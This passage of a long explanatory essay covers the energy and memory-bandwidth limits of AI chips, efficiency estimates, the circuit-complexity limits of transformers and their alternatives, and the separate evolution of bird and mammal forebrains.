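In 2014, fetching a number from DRAM took 800 times as much energy as multiplying by it. With HBM and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the ratio is now about 200, and nearly all of that gain came from moving the memory closer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a Google comparison of two manufacturing processes, in which the energy used by arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, the energy used by wires fell by less than a factor of two, and the energy used to access conventional external memory didn't fall at all. So the energy needed to move data a given distance is hard to reduce, but engineers can shorten the distance.

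### The memory wall

Memory also limits speed, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1995. If one operation in five needs a number from DRAM, and fetching it takes longer than five operations, memory alone determines how fast the program runs.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, but DRAM bandwidth rose only 100-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips only 30-fold. Newer chips continue the trend. Google's Ironwood chip, released in November 2025, does ten times as many 8-bit operations a second as the company's earlier v5p but has only 2.7 times the memory bandwidth, according to the specifications in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

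Part of the reason is that making a flat chip's features D times smaller fits D² times as many transistors into the same area, but at most D times as many wires through the chip's edge (Cannell, *Brain Efficiency*). Stacking memory on top of the processor would let wires connect across the whole surface instead. Ma and Patterson (2026) recommend this in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, but warn that a stack has less surface for releasing heat.

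### A worked example: one chip and 70 billion weights

The roofline model is the standard way to calculate the effect. A program's arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. If a chip has peak speed P and memory bandwidth B, the program can run no faster than the smaller of P and B × I. Memory bandwidth is therefore the limit when I is below P/B, and the chip's peak speed is the limit when I is above it.

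Ironwood can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 7,380 billion bytes a second, so its balance point is 625 operations per byte. Suppose it runs a language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights for one user. The model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

1. For each token, the chip reads all 70 billion bytes of weights. At 7,380 billion bytes a second, this takes 9.5 milliseconds, so the user gets at most about 105 tokens a second.
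2. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations per token. At 105 tokens a second, that is about 15 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the peak. The other 99.7% of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.
3. If the chip serves several users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Every extra user adds two operations per byte, so arithmetic and memory balance at about 313 users.

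*LLMET* gives a figure of 6.6 picojoules per bit for HBM. At that rate, reading the weights once takes about 3.7 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 joules. When 313 users share each reading, reading and arithmetic take about the same energy per token.

In practice a single chip can't reach that balance. Each conversation also needs its own key-value cache, which stores results for every earlier token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model needs a 1.3-gigabyte cache for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and a 43-gigabyte cache for one of 128,000. Ironwood's memory can hold the weights and the caches for about 100 of the shorter conversations. Reading all of that takes 28 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic units are busy only about 11% of the time. Companies get closer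 to the balance by spreading a model over many chips and compressing the caches.

Real systems fall short of the roofline's ceiling. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for a start-up designing a rival chip, measured a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, on Nvidia's B300 chip. For one user, each token took 2.15 milliseconds, although reading the data should have taken only about half a millisecond. They attribute most of the difference to the software and control steps that let the chip run any program. Each token used 994 millijoules of energy, of which the arithmetic needed 0.89. They estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap, but the B300 would still use hundreds of times as much energy as the arithmetic alone.

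### Cannell's calculation for a brain-sized network

Cannell applied the same reasoning to an artificial network as large as the brain, with about 10¹⁵ bits of weights. At his figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer, moving them 3 centimeters from memory to processor takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ joules, or about 3 kilojoules, per step. At 100 steps a second, the network would need 300 kilowatts, as much as 15,000 human brains use.

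The brain uses less energy to move data because its weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' signals travel. Since there are about 10,000 synapses for every neuron, Cannell estimates that moving only the signals takes about a ten-thousandth of the energy that moving the weights would take.

Physicists have criticized the theory behind his wire figure, but the answer does not depend on it. Reading 10¹⁵ bits from HBM at 6.6 picojoules per bit takes 6.6 kilojoules.

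The argument's conclusions about design are weaker. A chip that runs 1,000 copies of the same network can read the weights once for all of them, which reduces Cannell's 3 kilojoules to 3 joules per copy. Evolution could not use this method because no two animals have the same synapses. A data center would lose the savings too if each copy changed its own weights as it learned from its own experience, as brains do, and the energy would return to 3 kilojoules per copy. The pressure to keep weights in place therefore depends on how future systems learn as well as on physics.

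### Grids of multipliers

General-purpose processors are inefficient at multiplying matrices. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* estimates that fetching and preparing each instruction takes about 13 picojoules, more than a hundred times the energy of an 8-bit multiply-add. AI chip designers therefore try to get as much arithmetic as possible from each instruction and each number fetched.

Google began designing its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 2013. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip first loads a weight into every cell. Input numbers then enter from one side and move along the rows, while running totals move down the columns. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the running total and passes both to neighboring cells. The chip fetches each input once and uses it 256 times, and data inside the grid moves only one cell at a time. Jouppi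 (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the grid reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold.

Nvidia began with graphics chips, which have thousands of small programmable cores, and added tensor cores, which multiply small matrices. A matrix instruction does more arithmetic than an ordinary one, so a smaller share of its energy goes to overhead. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives figures for an older manufacturing process, in which every instruction uses about 30 picojoules in overhead. The arithmetic itself uses 1.5 picojoules in an ordinary multiply-add instruction and 110 in a matrix instruction.

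Two rival companies thus arrived at grids of multiply-add units fed by stacks of HBM. This is weak evidence of convergence, because their work was hardly independent. Engineers had proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, and both companies justified their designs in talks using energy figures for the same 45-nanometer process. Both also designed for the same operation, multiplying large matrices. If a chip must do this by the usual method, the grid may well be close to the only practical design, but this is little evidence about whether an intelligent system must multiply large matrices.

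Some of the similarity also comes from building on existing hardware and software. For the second TPU, Jouppi's team tried to invent no more than necessary. They started from a kind of processor that already had compilers (the programs that translate code into instructions), and they chose a 16-bit number format partly so that existing software would give the same results.

Beyond the grid, the designs differ. Cerebras builds a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, and both Cerebras and Groq tried to keep everything in on-chip SRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew that memory and that both companies had to add external DRAM. Google has split its latest TPU into one chip for training and another for serving users (Tom's Hardware, *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*). The training chip has 128 megabytes of on-chip memory. The serving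 chip has 384 megabytes, more HBM bandwidth, lower peak arithmetic throughput and a different network between chips. Google evidently needs different designs for training and serving, even though both chips face the same physical constraints.

AI chips resemble brains even less closely. Both do many multiplications in parallel and benefit from keeping memory nearby. But an AI chip runs on a clock, which XPU.pub estimates at about 1.1 gigahertz for Ironwood, while the brain has no central clock and is about a million times slower. A cell in the chip's grid holds a weight only briefly before another replaces it, whereas a synapse keeps its own weight and changes it through learning.

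### Is efficient hardware becoming brain-like?

Cannell predicted that it would, and several kinds of experimental chip test parts of the idea.

The simplest way to reduce data movement is to put digital arithmetic circuits among the memory. In 2023, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM described NorthPole, a chip that does this and needs no external memory while it runs a network. On a standard image-classification task, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. This supports Cannell's view of where memory should go. However, NorthPole's signals are ordinary digital numbers, and the network has to fit in the chip's own memory.

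For larger networks, engineers have tried to put processors inside DRAM chips. *Sangam* (2025), one such design, still uses most of its energy on data access, because opening and reading a row of DRAM takes energy wherever the processor is. Computation and communication use only about 5% to 20%. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, conclude that data centers should put processors near the memory but on separate chips. Processors inside the memory would get more bandwidth per watt, but logic circuits made with the DRAM manufacturing process are slow and use a lot of power. Programmers would also have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson consider the in-memory approach plausible for phones, which run smaller models.

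Analog chips come closer to the brain's design. They use Cannell's crossbar layout and do arithmetic with electric currents. The current through each device is the voltage across it times its conductance, and the currents on a shared wire add up. Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported in 2023 that a chip with 35 million such devices sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. They ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five of these chips at close to its normal accuracy. Ironwood manages at most about 4.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule if it draws a kilowatt, which is what XPU.pub infers from Google's figures for a full system. The analog chip's advantage is modest, and IBM demonstrated it on a network more than a thousand times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model above. Analog designs also have to convert signals between analog and digital form,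 and noise limits their precision, as Cannell's formula for synapses implies.

Spiking chips also copy the brain's signaling, sending spikes only when there is something to send. Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from the company's Loihi chip in 2021. They found that conventional feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, gained little or nothing from the chip. Networks with feedback, sparse activity and precisely timed spikes performed some tasks using orders of magnitude less time and energy. So the hardware helps when the program is brain-like too. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) favor brain-inspired computing in their survey, but they list combining spikes with large general-purpose models as an open problem.

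Other designs don't copy biology. A photonic processor multiplies with light. Researchers at Lightmatter reported in 2025 that theirs ran standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, fewer than a good electronic chip performs, partly because electronics still has to supply the inputs and read the outputs. Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise as part of the calculation. Denis Melanson and colleagues built one in 2025 from eight coupled circuits on a board and used it to invert small matrices. This shows that the method works but gives almost no evidence of how efficient it would be at scale.

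Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic and photonic chips are not ready for production at the scale of the largest models, and that processing in or near memory is the most promising response to the memory wall. Cannell's prediction is therefore partly right. Designers of efficient chips are moving memory closer to arithmetic, but the chips that run the leading models are as unlike neurons as ever in their physical medium and signals. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of selective borrowing over copying the brain for its own sake.

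The market isn't a fair test of these designs, though. Graphics chips still account for about 80% of AI processor revenue, and nearly all AI software is written for similar chips. Ma and Patterson write that "hardware advantages are irrelevant if it's too hard for software to use". This difficulty explains why unusual chips fail today, but it would matter much less for an AI system that could also rewrite the software.

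### How much room is left

Estimates of how much more efficient chips can become depend on which features of present designs they hold fixed.

| Estimate | Possible gain in operations per joule | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | About 10-fold for graphics chips | The same logic, speed and error rate |
| Ho and colleagues | About 200-fold | Digital chips with separate memory that lose the energy of each signal |
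| Forethought | About 3 million-fold | Only that computing erases bits |

Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the energy a chip uses per operation by adding the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge wires. They gave each quantity a range, such as 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, then drew thousands of random combinations from those ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. Because the work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100 performed 1.4 × 10¹², about 207 times fewer. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of five in either direction.

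Their weakest assumption is that wires across the whole chip are as short as those inside a multiplier. This largely leaves out fetching data from memory, which uses the most energy. They made the assumption deliberately to get an upper bound, but a real chip would gain less unless its designers also solved the memory problem. The number of transistors needed is also uncertain. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 5,000, and nobody knows how much of the difference designers can remove.

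*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to account for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips reach about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower.

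The estimate is a good guide to what the Landauer limit permits, but it doesn't predict what anyone could build. Its weakest assumption is the figure of 10 erasures. A conventional multiplier produces dozens of intermediate bits and discards them all, so reaching 10 would require a circuit that undoes most of its own steps. The estimate also assumes that each erasure uses the minimum possible energy, which takes slow and careful procedures, and it leaves out the energy needed to move data.

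Forethought's estimate for software is larger and rests on less. It runs:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations.
2. GPT-6, which was still in the future when Forethought wrote, would take about 10²⁹ to train if the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 continued. If its operations were as useful as the brain's, it would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.
3. Better training material and better learning methods than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
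4. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This calculation uses no physical law. Step 2 depends on a guess about one product, and the more wasteful that product is, the larger the estimated room for improvement. Step 3 is the weakest because it is a judgment about how far the brain is from the best possible learner, which nobody has measured. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. If it is even half right, most of the remaining room for improvement is in software, where limits on heat and bandwidth constrain design only indirectly.

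Even the Landauer limit applies only to machines that erase information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 could have come from any of the three, and the lost information has to leave as heat. Another gate keeps the first of two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying this gate twice restores the original bits, so no information is lost and the limit requires no heat. A reversible computer uses only steps that can be undone in this way. To avoid filling its memory with intermediate results, it copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backward to clear everything else. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that such computations have no known fundamental minimum energy in classical physics.

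The hardware also has to recover the energy of its signals instead of discarding it, which means raising and lowering voltages gradually. A circuit that takes ten times as long for each step loses roughly a tenth as much energy per step. Ten such circuits in parallel would do the work of one fast circuit on a tenth of the power, but would take up ten times the space. Ho and colleagues exclude these designs because they would require substantially redesigning the chip and carefully controlling the timing of every signal. A reversible machine would resemble a brain in being slow and massively parallel, but unlike any brain or current AI chip, it would keep or undo every intermediate result.

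## The transformer and the need to train in parallel

The grids of multipliers on AI chips are useful only when a network's arithmetic comes in large batches that don't depend on one another. Before 2017, most neural networks for language did not work that way.

### From one token at a time to all at once

A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each token it computes

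h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

Here h_t is the state after token t, x_t is a list of numbers standing for that token, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. To train the network on a text of 4,000 tokens, a computer carries out 4,000 of these steps in order, then 4,000 more backward to find how each weight contributed to the error. Training on many texts side by side keeps the chip busier, but the 8,000 steps for each text must still run one after another, however many chips are used.

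The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no running state. Each of its layers connects every token directly to the earlier ones through attention. The layer multiplies each token's numbers by three tables of weights to get three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

output_i = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_{l≤i} exp(q_i·k_l/√d)

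The score q_i·k_j is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and d is the length of each list. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that add to 1. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first token's value.

Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, write the attention calculation for a whole text as softmax(QKᵀ)V, where each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token. During training the computer already has the whole text, so it can calculate every row at once with a few large matrix multiplications. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, perhaps 80, not on the length of the text. The model still generates new text one token at a time, so serving a single user leaves most of a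 chip's multipliers idle.

In exchange, attention has to score every pair of tokens. A text of 4,000 tokens has about 8 million pairs, and one of 128,000 has about 8 billion. Several theorems say that no method can do much better, but they assume a conjecture about logic problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that AI has since refuted that conjecture.

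### Parallel in space and parallel in time

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the advantage of parallel computers over serial ones grows with size. If a flat computer doubles in length and width, a serial machine that fetches numbers from random places runs half as fast, while a parallel one has room for four times as many processors and can do four times the work. Cannell concludes that a huge memory with a slow clock makes better use of a limited budget for moving data than a small memory with a fast clock.

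This is a good argument for parallel hardware, but it doesn't favor the transformer over the recurrent network. The brain is massively parallel and full of feedback loops, yet it handles experience in the order it arrives. A transformer in training is also parallel over time, since it processes the first and last words of a document together.

Much of the pressure to train in parallel comes from the time and energy a chip spends fetching weights. If the chip processes thousands of tokens together, it can fetch the weights once for all of them. A brain doesn't have to fetch its weights. Companies also train in parallel because they want to get through trillions of tokens in months. Neither reason is a physical limit on learning.

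### What a shallow circuit can compute

Extra processors help only if the work can be divided among them, and computer scientists use circuits to measure how well it can be. A circuit is a network of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes to run when all the gates work in parallel.

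TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which test whether at least, or at most, a given number of their inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's single pass over its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. In outline:

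1. They assume that the number of bits in each of the transformer's numbers grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.
2. Threshold circuits can multiply such numbers, and add up a long list of them, in a fixed depth.
3. One layer is therefore a circuit of fixed depth.
4. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole pass has a fixed depth too.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to far more precise arithmetic than anyone uses in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested a general "parallelism tradeoff", in which any design as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. They called this speculative, but it follows almost from the definition for designs with a fixed number of parallel stages, because a pass through such a design is a shallow circuit whatever the stages do. They also suggested, without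 evidence, that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of solutions.

The tradeoff limits what transformers can do, but it applies equally to any rival that trains in the same way, so it can't explain why nearly everyone uses transformers.

### Five cards in a row

Keeping track of five cards as someone rearranges them is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose the cards start as ABCDE, and each instruction is five digits that give the old position of the card now in each place. The instruction 23145 turns ABCDE into BCADE, and then 12453 turns that into BCDEA. In the opposite order, the same two instructions give ABDEC and then BDAEC. Because the order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to determine the final arrangement.

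*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses problems of this kind to represent any task in which a text describes a series of changes and the reader must work out the final situation. The problem with five objects is as hard as any other in its family because all the others can be converted into it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains.

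A computer can solve the card problem in fewer steps than there are instructions. It can merge each pair of neighboring instructions into one, all at the same time, then merge pairs of the results, and so on. A list of 128 instructions takes seven rounds. The card problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Because longer lists need more rounds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough list unless there is some cleverer method.

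The card limit is a conjectured bound, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes that claim as a widely held conjecture. According to *Topology inside NC¹* (2026), mathematicians can't yet rule out that fixed-depth circuits with gates that count remainders, for example after division by 6, could solve every problem that takes exponential time, even though such circuits are no more powerful than threshold circuits.

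The limit becomes a proven one under a stricter assumption, that each number has a fixed number of bits however long the text. The transformer then fits in the smaller class AC⁰, which lacks threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones. A card tracker could, by swapping the first two cards for every 1 and checking whether they end up swapped, so AC⁰ circuits can't track the cards either. Under either assumption, the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't stop a deep transformer from tracking a hundred shuffles.

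*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps small transformers can track in a single pass. Each step was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess at the result is right one time in 60. Models with two layers tracked about 8 steps, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Doubling the depth roughly quadrupled the number of steps, so the layers were evidently merging steps and not just taking them one by one. On a problem where order doesn't matter, like adding up turns of a dial with 60 positions, a single pass still worked at 128 steps.

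### Buying back serial depth

A transformer can avoid the limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so 1,000 tokens give it 1,000 passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem explicitly excludes models that read their own output.

When He and colleagues trained models to write down the arrangement after every step, the models got every length up to 128 right. When they replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, also stayed at chance. That last failure probably comes from the training, since in theory a four-layer model can handle far more than two steps in a pass.

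Their test on larger models is weaker evidence about depth. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), solved 62% of four-step problems with written reasoning and at most 3% without it. But without written reasoning it did just as badly on the dial problem, which a shallow circuit can solve. A model with dozens of layers has enough of them to carry out four steps, so something other than the circuit limit caused the failure.

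A network can also gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. It escapes TC⁰ only if the number of repetitions grows with the length of the problem, though for the cards it needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) studies networks that repeat a layer until its output settles, and treats them as recurrent networks that give up some parallel training to be able to track state.

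State-space models looked like another way around the problem. They keep a running state, as recurrent networks do, but update it with the linear rule h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t. Applying A₁ and then A₂ is the same as applying A₂A₁, so a computer can merge updates in pairs, just as it merges card instructions, and process 128,000 tokens in about 17 rounds.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that the common versions nevertheless stay within TC⁰. In these versions, the matrix A_t either is the same at every step or only scales each number in the state separately. Scaling gives the same result in any order, so it can't represent a shuffle. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices* presents a design whose matrices can also move numbers between places in the state, and training can still combine the steps in pairs. The parallelism tradeoff is therefore less severe than it sounds, because a model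 can track the cards with a few more rounds of computation rather than thousands of steps in order.

Some problems need more depth. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem "inherently serial" if it can't be solved even when depth can grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. Their examples include predicting a row of cells that change according to a few local rules, and simulating many colliding particles. Tracking cards is a parallel problem by this definition. They assume, as most computer scientists do, that inherently serial problems exist.

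The hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper cites results from Aggarwal and Welleck in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones on mathematics problems, with the same total number of tokens. On a movement task for a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096. Both results show an advantage for depth, but voting is a crude way to use parallel computation. The theory also concerns the hardest cases of arbitrarily long problems, while a school mathematics question with a dozen steps fits easily into the fixed depth of a large transformer.

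Diffusion language models start with noise or blank tokens and refine the whole text over repeated passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network inside is limited to TC⁰, the diffusion model is too, even with infinitely many passes. In the work of He and colleagues, however, the passes can serve as reasoning steps if their number grows with the problem. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues assume an answer of fixed size and a network trained to remove noise accurately. Under those assumptions, a modest number of passes already comes close to the final answer. Their theorem doesn't cover a growing text, which can hold intermediate results.

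AI companies have largely settled on doing parallel and serial computation at different stages of training. They first train a model on existing text in parallel, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long chains of reasoning one token at a time and is rewarded for correct answers. This brings serial computation back into training at the stage where it is most useful.

### What current models share

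The companies with the strongest models publish little about their internal design, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models. The leading open-weight models of 2025 were all transformers with very similar designs. Most used a mixture of experts, which replaces a large block of weights in each layer with many smaller blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also use a mixture of experts.

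These models differ mostly in how they reduce the memory that attention needs in long conversations. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 store keys and values in compressed form. In Qwen3, several queries share each key and value, and gpt-oss adds layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens.

Linear attention makes a larger change by removing the softmax. The sum over earlier tokens can then be stored in a matrix of fixed size, S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and the output is S_t q_t. This is a recurrent network with a linear update, so linear attention and state-space models are closely related mathematically, although they began as different ideas. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

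But a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text. Saha and colleagues report that the substitutes for attention that need less computation all lose accuracy as models grow. Companies have responded with hybrids that keep some full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from late 2025, have three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with state-space layers. MiniMax's first large model of 2025 used mostly linear attention, but its M2 model that October returned to full attention throughout.

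Researchers propose new designs more often than they compare them with transformers at equal compute. Shen Nie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a diffusion language model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an ordinary transformer to predict text equally well. Later work by Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models do better when data is scarce and they can train on it many times. In 2025, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary transformers of equal total depth, and so of equal computation. The looped models, which had fewer distinct weights, were worse at predicting text, but the gap was much smaller on reasoning problems. Diffusion and looped models both work, and both usually contain transformer layers, so they differ from ordinary language models more in how they train or run than in their components.

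### Few good designs, or one kind of chip

The similarity may arise because few designs learn well at a large scale. Alternatively, many designs might learn well at that scale, but researchers keep the ones that suit existing chips and that other laboratories have already tested.

Sara Hooker gave the second explanation its name in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms for decades, but the algorithms became practical only when graphics chips, built for video games, turned out to be good at multiplying matrices.

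Recurrent networks have had this kind of bad luck. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which argues for recurrence in long tasks such as fixing bugs, reports that researchers largely avoid training through time because it doesn't parallelize. The paper's own recurrent workload was close to the worst case for current chips because it was limited by memory access, ran in many small pieces and often relied on the CPU.

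Some of the similarity also comes from copying. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes the model as similar in design to DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one independent case. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear both build on the same published form of linear attention, so their identical three-to-one ratio is weak evidence that this ratio is the best one.

Hardware doesn't explain everything, though. Diffusion models suit parallel chips as well as ordinary transformers do, and the 16-fold gap is in arithmetic, not in hours on a particular chip. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but fell behind on later ones. That comparison doesn't depend on how fast either network runs, so it suggests that attention itself is better at looking up exact details from far back. This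 would also explain why the hybrids keep some full attention.

This evidence suggests that some way of looking up stored details exactly may be nearly unavoidable for systems that handle long texts. Whether they need the rest of the transformer is much less certain. There are good physical reasons for hardware to be parallel, but the preference for huge matrix multiplications that process every token of a training document at once comes more from chips that store weights separately from the circuits that do arithmetic.

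To separate these explanations, researchers could give a recurrent design the same data, number of operations and amount of tuning as a transformer, then compare how much each learns per operation and per hour. If the recurrent design learns more per operation but less per hour, the chips explain its disadvantage, whereas if it learns less on both measures, the design itself does. Researchers could also check for copying by dating each group's work, since two groups that reach the same structure before either publishes are better evidence of independent convergence than a hundred that download it. A search by AI agents could also provide independent evidence, but only if it didn't start from a transformer's code.

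The most direct test, and the hardest to arrange, would be to give laboratories a large, well-supported chip that keeps every weight beside its multiplier and passes signals between steps with little delay. A recurrent network running on such a chip would not have to fetch all its weights again for every token. If the laboratories still chose transformers, the hardware lottery would be a much weaker explanation.

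## The forebrains of birds and mammals

Unlike companies that build transformers, which can read one another's papers, birds and mammals can't copy each other's brains. Their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, lived about 320 million years ago. Both inherited neurons and the basic plan of a vertebrate brain from it, then separately became much better at solving problems.

The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, changed the most. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers that handles perception, reasoning and, in humans, language. A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons with no obvious layers. A century ago, neuroanatomists took this to mean that birds act largely on reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

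### What crows and parrots can do

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 kinds of task, adapted from a set that other researchers had used with apes and children. In one, an experimenter shook one of two containers, either the full one or the empty one, and the raven had to work out from the noise which held food. A guess would be right half the time. In another, the raven had to keep track of hidden food as its container swapped places with others, and a guess would be right one time in three.

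At four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes, communication and learning from others. The paper does not list spatial tasks among these matches. The sample was small, with eight birds from four families, and the experimenters had raised the birds, which may have helped them. Pika and colleagues also warn that some tasks test only the beginnings of a skill. For example, a bird can follow a person's gaze without knowing what the person is thinking.

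In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues tested self-control in birds of the crow family. They taught the birds to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then replaced the tube with a transparent one. The birds had to go around to the opening instead of pecking at the food they could see. Ravens succeeded every time, jackdaws 97% of the time and New Caledonian crows 92%, about as well as great apes do.

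In 2020, Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor showed six kea, a New Zealand parrot, two jars with different mixtures of rewarding and worthless tokens. A person drew one hidden token from each jar, and the kea preferred the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding tokens, even when both jars held the same number of them. Great apes had passed similar tests.

Crow and parrot brains weigh only 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review. The evidence above doesn't show that birds match apes at everything.

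### Layers for the senses, clusters elsewhere

In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced connections in pigeon brains and found circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. In both, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. These combine the signals and drive output neurons, which send the result to other parts of the brain.

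In mammals, the stations are different layers of the same patch of cortex: roughly layer 4 for input, layers 2 and 3 for integration, and layers 5 and 6 for output. In birds, they are separate clusters of neurons in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large region with no obvious counterpart in mammals. Birds also have a similar circuit in the hyperpallium, which lies above the DVR.

Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues reported in 2020 that the resemblance extends to the arrangement of nerve fibers. They passed polarized light through thin slices of bird brain, where fibers alter the light depending on their direction, to map the fibers' layout. They also injected tracers to follow individual connections. According to *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025), this work showed that the sensory areas have layers and columns, with fibers crossing at right angles and the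 same small circuit repeated many times, much as in cortex.

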